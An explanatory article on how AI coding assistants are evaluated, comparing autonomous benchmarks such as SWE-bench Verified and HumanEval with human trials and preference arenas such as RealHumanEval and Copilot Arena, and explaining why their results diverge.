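# Coding Assistants in Human Trials and on Autonomous Benchmarks

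## What a benchmark score and a field trial each measure

Coding assistants are AI systems that write, change and explain computer code. The first widely used ones, from 2021 on, suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Newer ones work as agents that open and edit files, run programs and continue based on the results, often for a long time without help. Researchers measure these systems in two main ways. On an autonomous benchmark, a model works through a fixed set of tasks alone and software scores the results. In a human study, researchers record what programmers achieve, prefer or deliver when they work with a model.

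In early 2025, benchmark scores and a field trial seemed to disagree. According to METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, the leading models could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, without human help. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a randomized trial METR ran in the same months, experienced developers took 19% longer to do their work when they could use AI.

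The benchmark score and the trial result can both be right because they measure different things. The score is the share of tasks an assistant completes, and the trial result is the change in programmers' working time when they use one. Knowing how programmers work on shared software helps explain how much the two can differ.

### How a change enters a software project

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every past change. Most of the projects relevant here are open source, meaning anyone may read the code and propose changes. Many are on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories and discussion about them.

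Work often starts with an issue, which is a bug report, a feature request or another item on the project's to-do list. Suppose a user finds that a program crashes on a certain file and reports this in an issue. A developer edits a copy of the code and submits the change as a pull request (PR), a proposal to add it to the project. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the code, then reviews the PR. She may want a clearer name, missing documentation or a different approach, and the developer revises the change until she is satisfied. She then merges the PR, which makes the change part of the project.

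Projects also keep tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer. SWE-bench depends on the fact that developers usually add a test when they fix a bug. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so developers will notice if the bug returns.

### One SWE-bench task, step by step

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They selected those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only changes that made at least one test go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

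One benchmark task comes from Astropy, a library that astronomers use to handle data. The task provides the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before a human developer fixed the problem. Astropy can read tables in the QDP file format, but its reader accepted commands only in capital letters, although the QDP program accepts either case. A file beginning with "read serr 1 2" therefore crashed the reader. The user who opened the issue supplied such a file, the steps to reproduce the crash and the error message.

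The AI must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, wrote a one-line patch that changed the capitals to lower case in the pattern Astropy uses to recognise QDP commands. The pattern then matched the lower-case commands from the issue but no longer matched the upper-case ones, which had always worked. The human developer kept the pattern and made the matching ignore case. The developer also made Astropy accept a lower-case "no", the format's marker for a missing value, which the issue text does not mention.

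The next part is the automated grader, which for this task is a set of nine tests that determine whether the attempt counts. One is a fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and must pass once the issue is resolved. The other eight are pass-to-pass tests, which pass on the old code and must still pass afterward, to guard against a fix that breaks something else. Claude 2's patch failed the fail-to-pass test and some of the pass-to-pass tests.

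A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fails one test scores zero, the same as an empty patch. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Jimenez and colleagues also examined the patches that scored zero. When they gave Claude 2 the files that needed editing, it wrote 1,078 patches that the grader could apply. Of these, 110 resolved the issue, 26 fixed it but broke something else, 35 passed only some of the new tests, and 907 passed none of them. When a search tool picked the files instead, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of all tasks, the best result in the original paper.

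A patch that passes the tests may still not be good enough to merge. In another task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude 2 passed every test but wrote its own conversion function where the existing code already had an option for the purpose. A maintainer could reasonably have sent the patch back, but maintainers take no part in the scoring. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass.

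### What SWE-bench Verified changed

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in which a user asks why scikit-learn ignores a certain setting. To pass, a solution had to show a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen while discussing their pull request. The AI can't see that discussion or the tests.

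OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI then drew 500 of the remaining tasks to make SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of that gain could have come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening mostly removed impossible tasks.

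The tasks kept in SWE-bench Verified are generally smaller than those in the METR trial, which took two hours on average. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the reviewers estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer who knows the code under 15 minutes, and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Those estimates may be low. When METR had engineers fix four issues from the under-15-minutes group, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. About 87% of the benchmark's tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

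### The harness around the model

A language model on its own only produces text. The software that turns this text into action is called the harness, or scaffold. It gives the model instructions, tools and context, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop in which the agent receives the issue text, takes an action such as editing a file or running a test, receives the outcome, and continues until it chooses the action "finish". The harness then collects the edits into a patch. Anthropic gives an example from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified. The model looked through the repository, wrote a script that reproduced the bug, changed the source code and ran the script again. It submitted after 12 steps, though other attempts took more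 than 100.

The choice of harness can change scores a lot. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Brand and Denain give a score of 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 70.2% for the same model in a custom harness. Both figures are above the 40–52% that METR cites for the leading models of those months, so even the benchmark side of the comparison with field trials depends on whose set-up one trusts.

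For this reason, the SWE-bench website has a separate ranking, "Bash Only", that is meant to compare language models, alongside a general ranking that allows entrants to build any system they like. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks for its *SWE-bench Verified* page and substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a jump in its scores around then may not come from the models.

A percentage also applies only to the tasks in one benchmark. Time horizon is meant to be easier to compare across benchmarks. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Researchers time skilled people on many tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should solve about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, and a larger share of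 shorter ones. The hour refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs or how much time it saves.

### Four ways to measure people

Human studies differ in what they hold fixed, and so in what could explain a difference between programmers with AI and programmers without it.

| Measurement | What it holds fixed | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous benchmark | The tasks and the tests; in a careful comparison, the harness too | Share of tasks that pass every test |
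| Randomized trial | Chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so the groups are alike on average | Usually the time to finish, or how much of a set task people complete |
| Field experiment | The setting is people's real work; in the stronger versions chance also decides who gets AI | Often output over weeks or months, such as pull requests; sometimes time |
| Preference arena | The request and the person who judges | Which of two models' outputs the user chooses |
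| Observational data | Nothing by design; researchers adjust for differences afterwards | Whatever company logs and repositories already contain |

Randomizing access to AI guards against selection effects, the bias that arises when the people or tasks in one group differ systematically from those left out of it. Programmers who take up AI early may be keener, or their work may suit it better. Random assignment prevents such systematic differences, so the difference in results between the groups is an estimate of uplift, the improvement in a person's speed or output that access to AI causes.

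Many randomized trials take place in a laboratory, where everyone does the same invented exercise. This makes people easy to compare, but Becker and colleagues point out that such exercises tend to be self-contained and need little knowledge of an existing project. Field experiments use real work, but it is harder to decide what to measure. Earlier studies of real work had found increases of 14–51% in measures such as lines of code, commits and pull requests. AI can raise all of these without anybody getting more done, because it may write longer code for the same function or lead developers to split one pull request into three.

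The METR trial was both a randomized trial and a field experiment. Developers listed real issues from their own projects before a simulated coin flip decided, issue by issue, whether they could use AI, so AI could not inflate the number of tasks. The recorded time included both the work up to the pull request and the revisions that reviewers asked for. Developers did not have to use AI on the issues where it was allowed, so the trial measured the effect of permission to use AI, which is close to the choice that a programmer or an employer faces.

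A preference arena shows users two models' outputs for the same request and ranks the models by which outputs users pick. This can show which model programmers like better, but not whether either one saved them time, because there is no comparison group working without AI. Observational data cover far more people and far longer periods than would be practical in any trial, but they are subject to the selection effect that randomization removes.

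### Less time and more speed

For trials that record time, the standard result is the change in completion time:

change in completion time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means AI saved time. At −50% the work takes half as long, at 0% AI makes no difference, and at +100% it takes twice as long. The formula compares averages over two groups of tasks because no developer can work on the same issue twice without knowledge from the first attempt.

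A percentage cut in task time produces a larger percentage gain in speed. If AI cuts a developer's two-hour tasks by 20%, to 96 minutes each, she finishes five in an eight-hour day instead of four. Her speed is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times what it was, a 25% increase. The gap widens as the effect grows, and 50% less time doubles the speed. The 19% increase in task time in the METR trial corresponds to 1 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.84 times the normal speed.

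Published figures often conflate a reduction in time with an increase in speed. Becker and colleagues use "speedup" for a percentage reduction in time, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the word properly refers to a rate. In an update on a later trial, METR (2026) reports a "speedup of -18%", which means that tasks took 18% less time, or that developers worked at about 1.22 times their usual speed.

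A benchmark score alone cannot show whether AI saves a developer time. Suppose an issue takes her 60 minutes alone, and an AI solves half of such issues. She tries the AI first and does the job herself if it fails. If instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its patch take 20 minutes in total, she spends 20 minutes when the AI succeeds and 80 when it fails. The average is 50 minutes, 17% less than working alone. If the same steps take 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, 17% more than working alone. The AI's score is 50% in both cases. She breaks even when the steps take 30 minutes, which is her time alone multiplied by the AI's success rate. A developer who knows her project well enough to fix the issue in 30 minutes breaks even at 15.

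## 2021–2024: first trials of code completion, and RealHumanEval

The first human trials of coding assistants tested autocomplete and chat tools rather than today's agents. Programmers using those tools still had to decide where the code went, run it and repair it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), an economics paper about the agent Claude Code, classes the tools in the best-known early trials as a first generation that offered only completion or conversation. The percentages from those trials are now dated, but later studies had the same measurement problems.

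### HumanEval and the model behind Copilot

In 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a language model trained on public code from GitHub, together with HumanEval, which was one of the most widely used autonomous benchmarks of those years. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote its 164 small problems by hand (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) because Codex's training data already contained solutions to many published problems. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest, and tests (7.7 per problem on average) check whether the function works.

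The problems vary a lot in difficulty. Codex succeeded in about 90% of attempts to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, 17% for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and 0.5% for one that undoes a rearrangement of letters in groups of three. Over the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt each, and GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, solved none.

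Chen and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. They generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random are all wrong. If 10 of the 200 attempts at a problem are right, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%. Codex reached 70.2% at pass@100, but that figure assumes that something can pick out the right attempt from the hundred, as tests can. Chen and colleagues noted that someone using autocomplete has no tests at that moment and wants to see a single suggestion.

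A production version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, the autocomplete tool that most of the early trials used.

### A toy web server and a Google logging service

The largest effect came from a very small task. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022 to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, in JavaScript. The server did not use a network and only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response. The researchers randomly assigned who got Copilot. They measured the time until a submission passed all 12 tests, which participants could read in advance. Pay ranged from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing in half an hour or less.

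Participants with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a 55.8% reduction (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%). These averages cover only the people who finished, 35 of the 45 in the Copilot group and 35 of the 50 in the control group. Randomization made the full groups comparable, but the finishers may not be.

The set-up also suited Copilot because the instructions were a comment in the starter code. Copilot builds its prompts from the code in the editor, so they probably included the whole assignment, much as a HumanEval prompt includes the whole problem.

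Two years later, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a task closer to their jobs. The engineers started from ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that logs messages from an invented product, then update the tests and build files to match. Half could use three of Google's AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to the surrounding code and turned typed requests into edits.

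The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. By chance, however, the AI group had more heavy coders. In that group, 44% said they coded at least five hours a day, against 28% of the control group, and heavy coders were faster in both groups. Paradis and colleagues adjusted for this and for seniority, and compared logarithms of the times so that a few very long sessions counted for less. They estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, with a confidence interval from a 40% cut to a 3% increase. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, is 0.086, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the often-quoted 21% is plausible but uncertain. Paradis and colleagues think the effect is smaller than in the web-server trial mainly because they tested Google staff rather than freelancers of mixed experience, but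 the tools and the task also differed.

### Counting pull requests at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments in which developers did their ordinary work. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large, anonymous electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. Across 4,867 developers, those using Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a wide confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The estimates by company were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's differs significantly from zero.

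The 26% is an estimate for developers who started using Copilot because their company offered it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and take-up reached 42.5% only after two reminder emails months later. To estimate the effect of use, Cui and colleagues in essence divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in take-up. If 40% of one group adopts a tool and the whole group's output rises by 4%, the gain per adopter is 10%. At Microsoft and Accenture, before the control groups got access, the estimated effect of the offer itself was 4.7% more pull requests, which is not distinguishable from zero. A manager who offers such a tool without requiring it should expect something nearer the smaller figure until more people use it.

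Accenture abandoned a fourth experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The remaining developers completed an estimated 39% fewer pull requests with Copilot, but the margin of error is so large that the figure means little alone. Including this experiment lowers the combined estimate of the increase from 26% to 21%.

When METR planned its own trial, Becker and colleagues criticised both kinds of study. They argued that simple exercises favour AI. A basic web server is unlike most software work, and language models have probably trained on many similar programs, which gives them an advantage they would not have on an unfamiliar project. This objection applies most to the web-server trial. Google's task required knowledge of the company's internal systems, though it was still an exercise with a clear end.

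The company experiments are open to METR's other objection, that AI can raise counts of commits and pull requests without more work getting done. Cui and colleagues defend the pull request as a unit of work because each organisation has fairly stable conventions about its size. But those conventions may change once Copilot makes small changes easier to write. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot, which is evidence against a large increase in bad code but doesn't show that each pull request contained as much work as before. The Accenture results are another reason for doubt. Developers there compiled their code 92% more often with Copilot, while the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%, as one would expect if they were accepting suggestions and checking afterwards whether they worked.

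### RealHumanEval: seven models in one editor

Each of these trials tested a single tool or one company's set of tools, so none could show whether a model with a higher benchmark score makes a better assistant. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed that question in *The RealHumanEval*. They built a website with a plain code editor that could connect to different models, and compared seven models with one another and with a control group that had no AI.

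In order of increasing HumanEval score, the models were CodeLlama-7b, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters; its larger sibling CodeLlama-34b; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The first three each had an autocomplete version and a chat version, while GPT-4o had only a chat version, making seven assistants in total. In the autocomplete conditions, a grey suggestion appeared whenever participants stopped typing for two seconds, and they could press Tab to accept it. In the chat conditions, participants asked questions in a side window and could copy code from the answers.

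Mozannar and colleagues recruited 263 people in the United States through university mailing lists and social media. They excluded those who completed no task or who stopped writing code for 15 minutes, which left 243. The control group had 39 people, and each of the other groups had about 25 to 35. After a warm-up, participants had 35 minutes to solve as many Python tasks as they could, one after another, and could skip a task after ten minutes. They could not search the web.

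Mozannar and colleagues divided 17 tasks into five overlapping sets and gave each participant one set. Nine tasks were algorithmic puzzles, eight of them from HumanEval. Four involved completing or changing existing code, such as a class that stores users' passwords and checks their logins. The other four were data tasks, most of which involved turning one table into another. Hidden tests determined whether a solution was correct, as on an autonomous benchmark, but a person wrote or approved each solution before submitting it.

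HumanEval gives the model the full description of the function it must write. The most important difference in RealHumanEval is that the description was in a separate panel that the model could not access. The autocomplete models received only the code around the cursor, and the chat models received only the participant's messages, without the code in the editor. Mozannar and colleagues meant this to imitate ordinary work, in which the programmer has a task in mind and the assistant has only as much information about it as the programmer has typed.

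One of the data tasks shows how much this could matter. Participants saw a table with five columns and the table it should become, with no explanation of the steps between them. The new first column is a running total of the old first column, the second adds 1 to each value in the old second column, and the third is the sum of the old third and fourth. Two rows of zeros are added at the end. Participants had to work out these steps themselves, or put enough of both tables into the chat for the model to do so. A model that was excellent at writing code from a clear description could still be of little use until somebody supplied that description.

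### Faster work, but not more of it

Participants without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, or about 20% (p = 0.04), when the autocomplete and chat groups were combined. Participants took 64 seconds less with CodeLlama-34b and 60 seconds less with GPT-4o, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.12 and 0.10). Those with CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds longer than those without AI.

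No model significantly raised the number of tasks that people completed. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that the 35-minute session was too short, and a rough calculation supports this. Participants completed 3.6 tasks on average, so saving 78 seconds on each would free less than five minutes, and one more task would have taken over five. Participants with AI did attempt more tasks. The time per solved task leaves out any effort that people spent on tasks they gave up.

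The savings also depended on the kind of task. With AI, people took 26% less time on data tasks and 17% less on completing or changing existing code, but 11% more on algorithmic puzzles, even though most of the puzzles came from HumanEval, the benchmark on which these models had been scored. This is partly because Mozannar and colleagues deliberately included some problems that GPT-3.5 got wrong. It solved so many HumanEval problems that participants could otherwise have simply accepted every suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues call these differences suggestive, which seems right given how few people were in each group.

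### When an 85% better score brought 8% faster work

The study's best-known comparison uses the chat versions of three models. CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster, with an interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people using it were only 8.3% faster than those using CodeLlama-34b, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster.

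The 19% and 85% must be relative differences, because as percentage points they would add up to more than 100. If the weakest model solved 35% of the problems, for example, the middle one would solve about 42% and the strongest about 77%. The 7-point improvement would then have come with a larger gain in speed than the 35-point improvement.

If speed had risen in proportion to the score, the 85% step should have produced about four and a half times the gain of the 19% step. The central estimates rule this out, because the time would have to fall by more than 100%. The intervals do allow it, however. If the true gain from the 19% step was 2.8%, the bottom of its range, a proportional gain from the 85% step would be about 12.5%, which easily fits the data. A proportional relationship is therefore unlikely but still possible. The results are also consistent with participants being up to about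 a quarter faster with GPT-3.5 than with CodeLlama-34b. With around 30 people in each group, the study was too small to settle the question.

Even so, there are good reasons to expect some flattening. An assistant can shorten the time people spend writing code, but they still have to read the task, decide what they want and check the result. Once writing the code takes little time, a better model can save little more. Hiding the task description from the assistant also contributes, because HumanEval scores measure how well a model solves a fully stated problem, and many participants complained that the AI lacked context. These complaints were not significantly less common with GPT-3.5 than with the weaker models.

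GPT-4o seems to extend the pattern, since people using it were not significantly faster than people using GPT-3.5 in chat. But Mozannar and colleagues added GPT-4o after its release in 2024, when the other groups had already taken part, so participants were not randomly assigned to use it rather than GPT-3.5 or no AI. The later participants may have been stronger or weaker programmers, or more used to chatbots, and any such difference could hide an effect of the model or be mistaken for one. The comparison between CodeLlama-7b, CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 is better evidence because it does not have this problem.

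Other weaknesses affect the whole study. Mozannar and colleagues planned for 50 people per condition but got about 30, so they combined the autocomplete and chat groups of each model for their main analysis. They had registered the design in advance, but not the analysis. They also excluded everyone who completed no task, which could have biased the comparison slightly if more people finished nothing with some assistants than with others.

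The participants and tasks limit how widely the result applies. About 80% of the participants were computer science students, though only 35% of all participants had less than two years of professional programming experience. It isn't clear how this would affect the result. Less experienced people seemed to gain more from AI in the web-server trial and at Microsoft, while senior engineers seemed to gain more at Google, and most of these differences were not statistically significant. The tasks needed no knowledge of a large project, and an experienced programmer could solve each in under 20 minutes. The website may have made AI look less useful than it was, because it lacked features of commercial assistants and its autocomplete cut suggestions off at a random length, leaving some functions half written. The ban on web searches probably made AI look more useful, because programmers without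 AI would normally have looked things up, as the control group in the web-server trial was free to do.

### Acceptance rate as a measure

Most companies would rather not run a trial each time they change a model, so they look for signs of usefulness in data they already have. For autocomplete, they usually used the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) argued for this measure at GitHub in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. They surveyed Copilot users in early 2022 and matched 2,047 replies to usage logs. Users rated their agreement with statements such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot" on a five-point scale.

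Of all the measures in the logs, acceptance rate correlated most closely with these ratings, more closely than the amount of code Copilot contributed or the share of accepted suggestions that programmers left unchanged for a while. But the correlation was only 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match, so acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in the ratings. Ziegler and colleagues recommended it only for coarse monitoring. The ratings also measure how productive people felt, which may not match how fast they worked.

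RealHumanEval made it possible to compare acceptance with measured time.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat messages from which people copied code | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

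CodeLlama-34b ranked last on every measure of preference, although people using it saved more than a minute per task and people using CodeLlama-7b saved no time. A company choosing between the two by acceptance rate would have picked CodeLlama-7b. Participants' comments partly explain the low ranking. Of those who had CodeLlama-34b as autocomplete, 54% mentioned missing context, against about 30% for the other two models, and some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about ten seconds to answer, twice as long as the others. These problems annoyed people but did not measurably slow them down.

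The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), as could the differences in copying. GPT-3.5, which had the highest acceptance rate, also saved the most time. With only three models, Mozannar and colleagues could show that a model with a higher acceptance rate may help programmers less, but not how often this happens.

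RealHumanEval also measured how often accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, and this survival rate matched programmers' speed more closely than the acceptance rate did. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. People often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so measuring survival excludes some useless acceptances. GitHub's survey had found acceptance to be the better predictor, but of people's opinions rather than their working time.

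Acceptance rates are also hard to compare between studies. Copilot's was 27% in GitHub's data and the average in RealHumanEval was 11%, but the tools differed in when they made suggestions and how long the suggestions were. Participants in RealHumanEval were between three and ten times as likely to accept a suggestion they had requested as one that appeared unasked, so a tool could raise its rate by interrupting less. The rate also varies with the programmer. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that developers who had completed fewer pull requests before the experiment accepted slightly more of Copilot's suggestions than those who had completed more (25.9% compared with 24.2%). An acceptance rate also cannot show which of two models a programmer would choose, because each suggestion appears alone. Copilot Arena, a preference arena inside a code editor, later offered programmers suggestions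 from two models for the same place in their code.

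## 2024–2025: preferences recorded while people program

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. But they ask about code in a chat window, away from their own projects, and only 40% of the coding requests contain any code. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved the comparison into the code editor.

### How Copilot Arena collects a vote

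Copilot Arena is a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer stops typing for half a second, it sends the code around the cursor to two models. Once both have answered, it shows their completions in grey, one above the other in random order. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and a programmer who wants neither keeps typing. Accepting a completion inserts it into the file and counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. The extension reveals the models' names only after the vote.

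Because the extension waits for both answers, a fast model can't win votes by responding first. But users must then wait for the slower model, and they voted less often the longer they waited. Chi and colleagues therefore used past response times to estimate how long each pair of models would take, and drew fast pairs more often than slow ones. They kept this weighting mild enough that every model still got at least 2,000 votes. The median wait fell from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

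Programmers often add code in the middle of a file, so a completion has to fit the code on both sides. Chat models such as GPT-4o had trouble with this because they learned to write from beginning to end. When asked only for the missing piece, they often got the formatting wrong or repeated code that was already there. In one test, GPT-4o mini's answer left the condition "balance < 0:" in the file twice. The researchers changed the prompt to ask the model to start with the last bit of code before the gap and finish with the first bit after it. The extension then deletes the repeated code. On 1,640 gap-filling exercises made from HumanEval, this helped in 93% of the combinations of model and prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 56.1% to 73.0%, and that of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, rose from 7.4% to 49%.

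### From votes to strengths

In three months, the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions from ten models, all released in 2024, and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. Counting each model's wins would be unfair to one that happened to meet strong opponents. Chi and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, the usual remedy, which gives every model a strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

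probability that A beats B = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

A computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Only differences between strengths matter, so one model is set to zero, in this case Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral. DeepSeek Coder came first with 0.07 and GPT-4o mini last with −0.15. The formula converts this difference of 0.22 into a 55.5% chance that DeepSeek Coder wins a vote between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.06, was practically level with DeepSeek Coder, and five models in the middle scored between −0.04 and −0.07, so their order is mostly chance.

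The gaps are small partly because users picked the top completion 86% of the time. The random order keeps this habit from favouring any model, but the habit still dilutes real preferences. If 72% of votes went to the top completion whatever it contained, and the other 28% depended only on the code, half of that 28% would also go to the top completion, which gives 86%. The random order would split the 72% evenly between the two models, so DeepSeek Coder would have to win about 70% of the votes that depended on the code to win 55.5% of all votes.

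Copilot Arena users took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion and nine to accept the bottom one, and Chi and colleagues conclude that they were not pressing Tab automatically. But someone who read the top completion, found it good enough and never looked at the other would also take a few seconds, so nobody knows how many votes for the top completion reflect a comparison. For this reason, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), which reuses Copilot Arena's records, keeps only the votes for the bottom completion.

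### Does the ranking disagree with benchmarks?

Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with others using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking. It was between −0.15 and 0.10 with three autonomous benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench.

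The Copilot Arena paper attributes the difference from benchmark rankings to the mix of work. Its users wrote in 103 programming languages, and only 18% of their tasks were algorithm design, the kind of problem that many benchmarks take from coding competitions. The median request contained about 1,600 characters of surrounding code, but one in twenty had more than 18,000, far more than any problem in those benchmarks. If models differ in how well they handle such work, a benchmark without it will rank them differently than users do.

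To check this, they split the votes by type of task. The win rate shifted by more than 16.6 percentage points between algorithm design and ordinary website and server code in 14 of the 45 pairs of models. There were 8 such shifts between shorter and longer contexts, 7 between code with and without a gap to fill, and only 3 between Python and other languages. Two small models with good benchmark results, Qwen 2.5 Coder and GPT-4o mini, mostly had lower win rates outside algorithm design, as the explanation predicts. Some of these shifts are probably noise, because an average pair of models had about 260 votes, fewer than 50 of which would be on algorithm design, and a win rate based on so few votes is typically off by about 7 points. But chance is unlikely to account for all 14 shifts, so the type of task probably matters.

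There may be no disagreement to explain. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and even the 0.62 is below that. A rough 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0 to 0.9, and around 0.10 from −0.6 to 0.7. Some benchmark comparisons had only eight models, so they are even less precise. The data are compatible with Copilot Arena agreeing equally well with Chatbot Arena and with the benchmarks.

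The low correlations are not evidence about SWE-bench either way, because it was not among the three benchmarks and none of them had models repair a whole repository. The models' strengths depend on the gap-filling workaround, which may suit some models better than others. When Chi and colleagues ran DeepSeek Coder with the workaround instead of its built-in gap filling, its strength hardly changed (0.06 compared with 0.07), but the interval was wide.

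Votes were also recorded only when a programmer accepted a completion, which happened about once per 390 suggestions. If both completions were useless, the programmer kept typing and no vote was recorded, so the ranking can't show how often even the best model was useful. Choosing a completion also doesn't show that it saved time. In RealHumanEval, people worked faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b but liked the larger model less. As Chi and colleagues point out, votes do have one advantage over tests, because a completion with a small mistake may still be worth accepting, while a benchmark would score it zero.

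### EDIT-Bench: real requests, scored by tests

An arena needs thousands of new votes for each new model, so several of the same researchers turned real requests into an autonomous benchmark, *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They built another extension, this time for instructed editing, in which a programmer highlights some code and types what should change. The requests were short and messy. One user wrote "do not use R style, use python style", and others pasted in only an error message. A model has to work out from the code what the person wants.

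The extension recorded 2,672 accepted edits from 458 users. About 1,700 were in Python or JavaScript. After removing near-duplicates and trivial requests, the researchers had about 470 left, and they managed to build working tests for 109 of these. Five experienced programmers wrote the tests, and another team member checked each set. The researchers had first tried a coding agent, but it kept writing tests that looked for particular text in the source code instead of checking what the program did. The researchers then translated the problems into other languages, which brought the total to 540.

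Of the 40 models tested in 2025, only Claude Sonnet 4 solved more than 60% of the problems, scoring 64.8%. Instructions for the harder half of the problems were just over a fifth as long as those in the benchmark as a whole. Models did best at fixing bugs, averaging 52.2%, and worst at adding features, averaging 39.6%. Yet 43% of the requests were for new features and only 22% were for bug fixes. A benchmark made mostly of bug fixes, like SWE-bench Verified, will therefore tend to overstate how well a model handles everyday requests.

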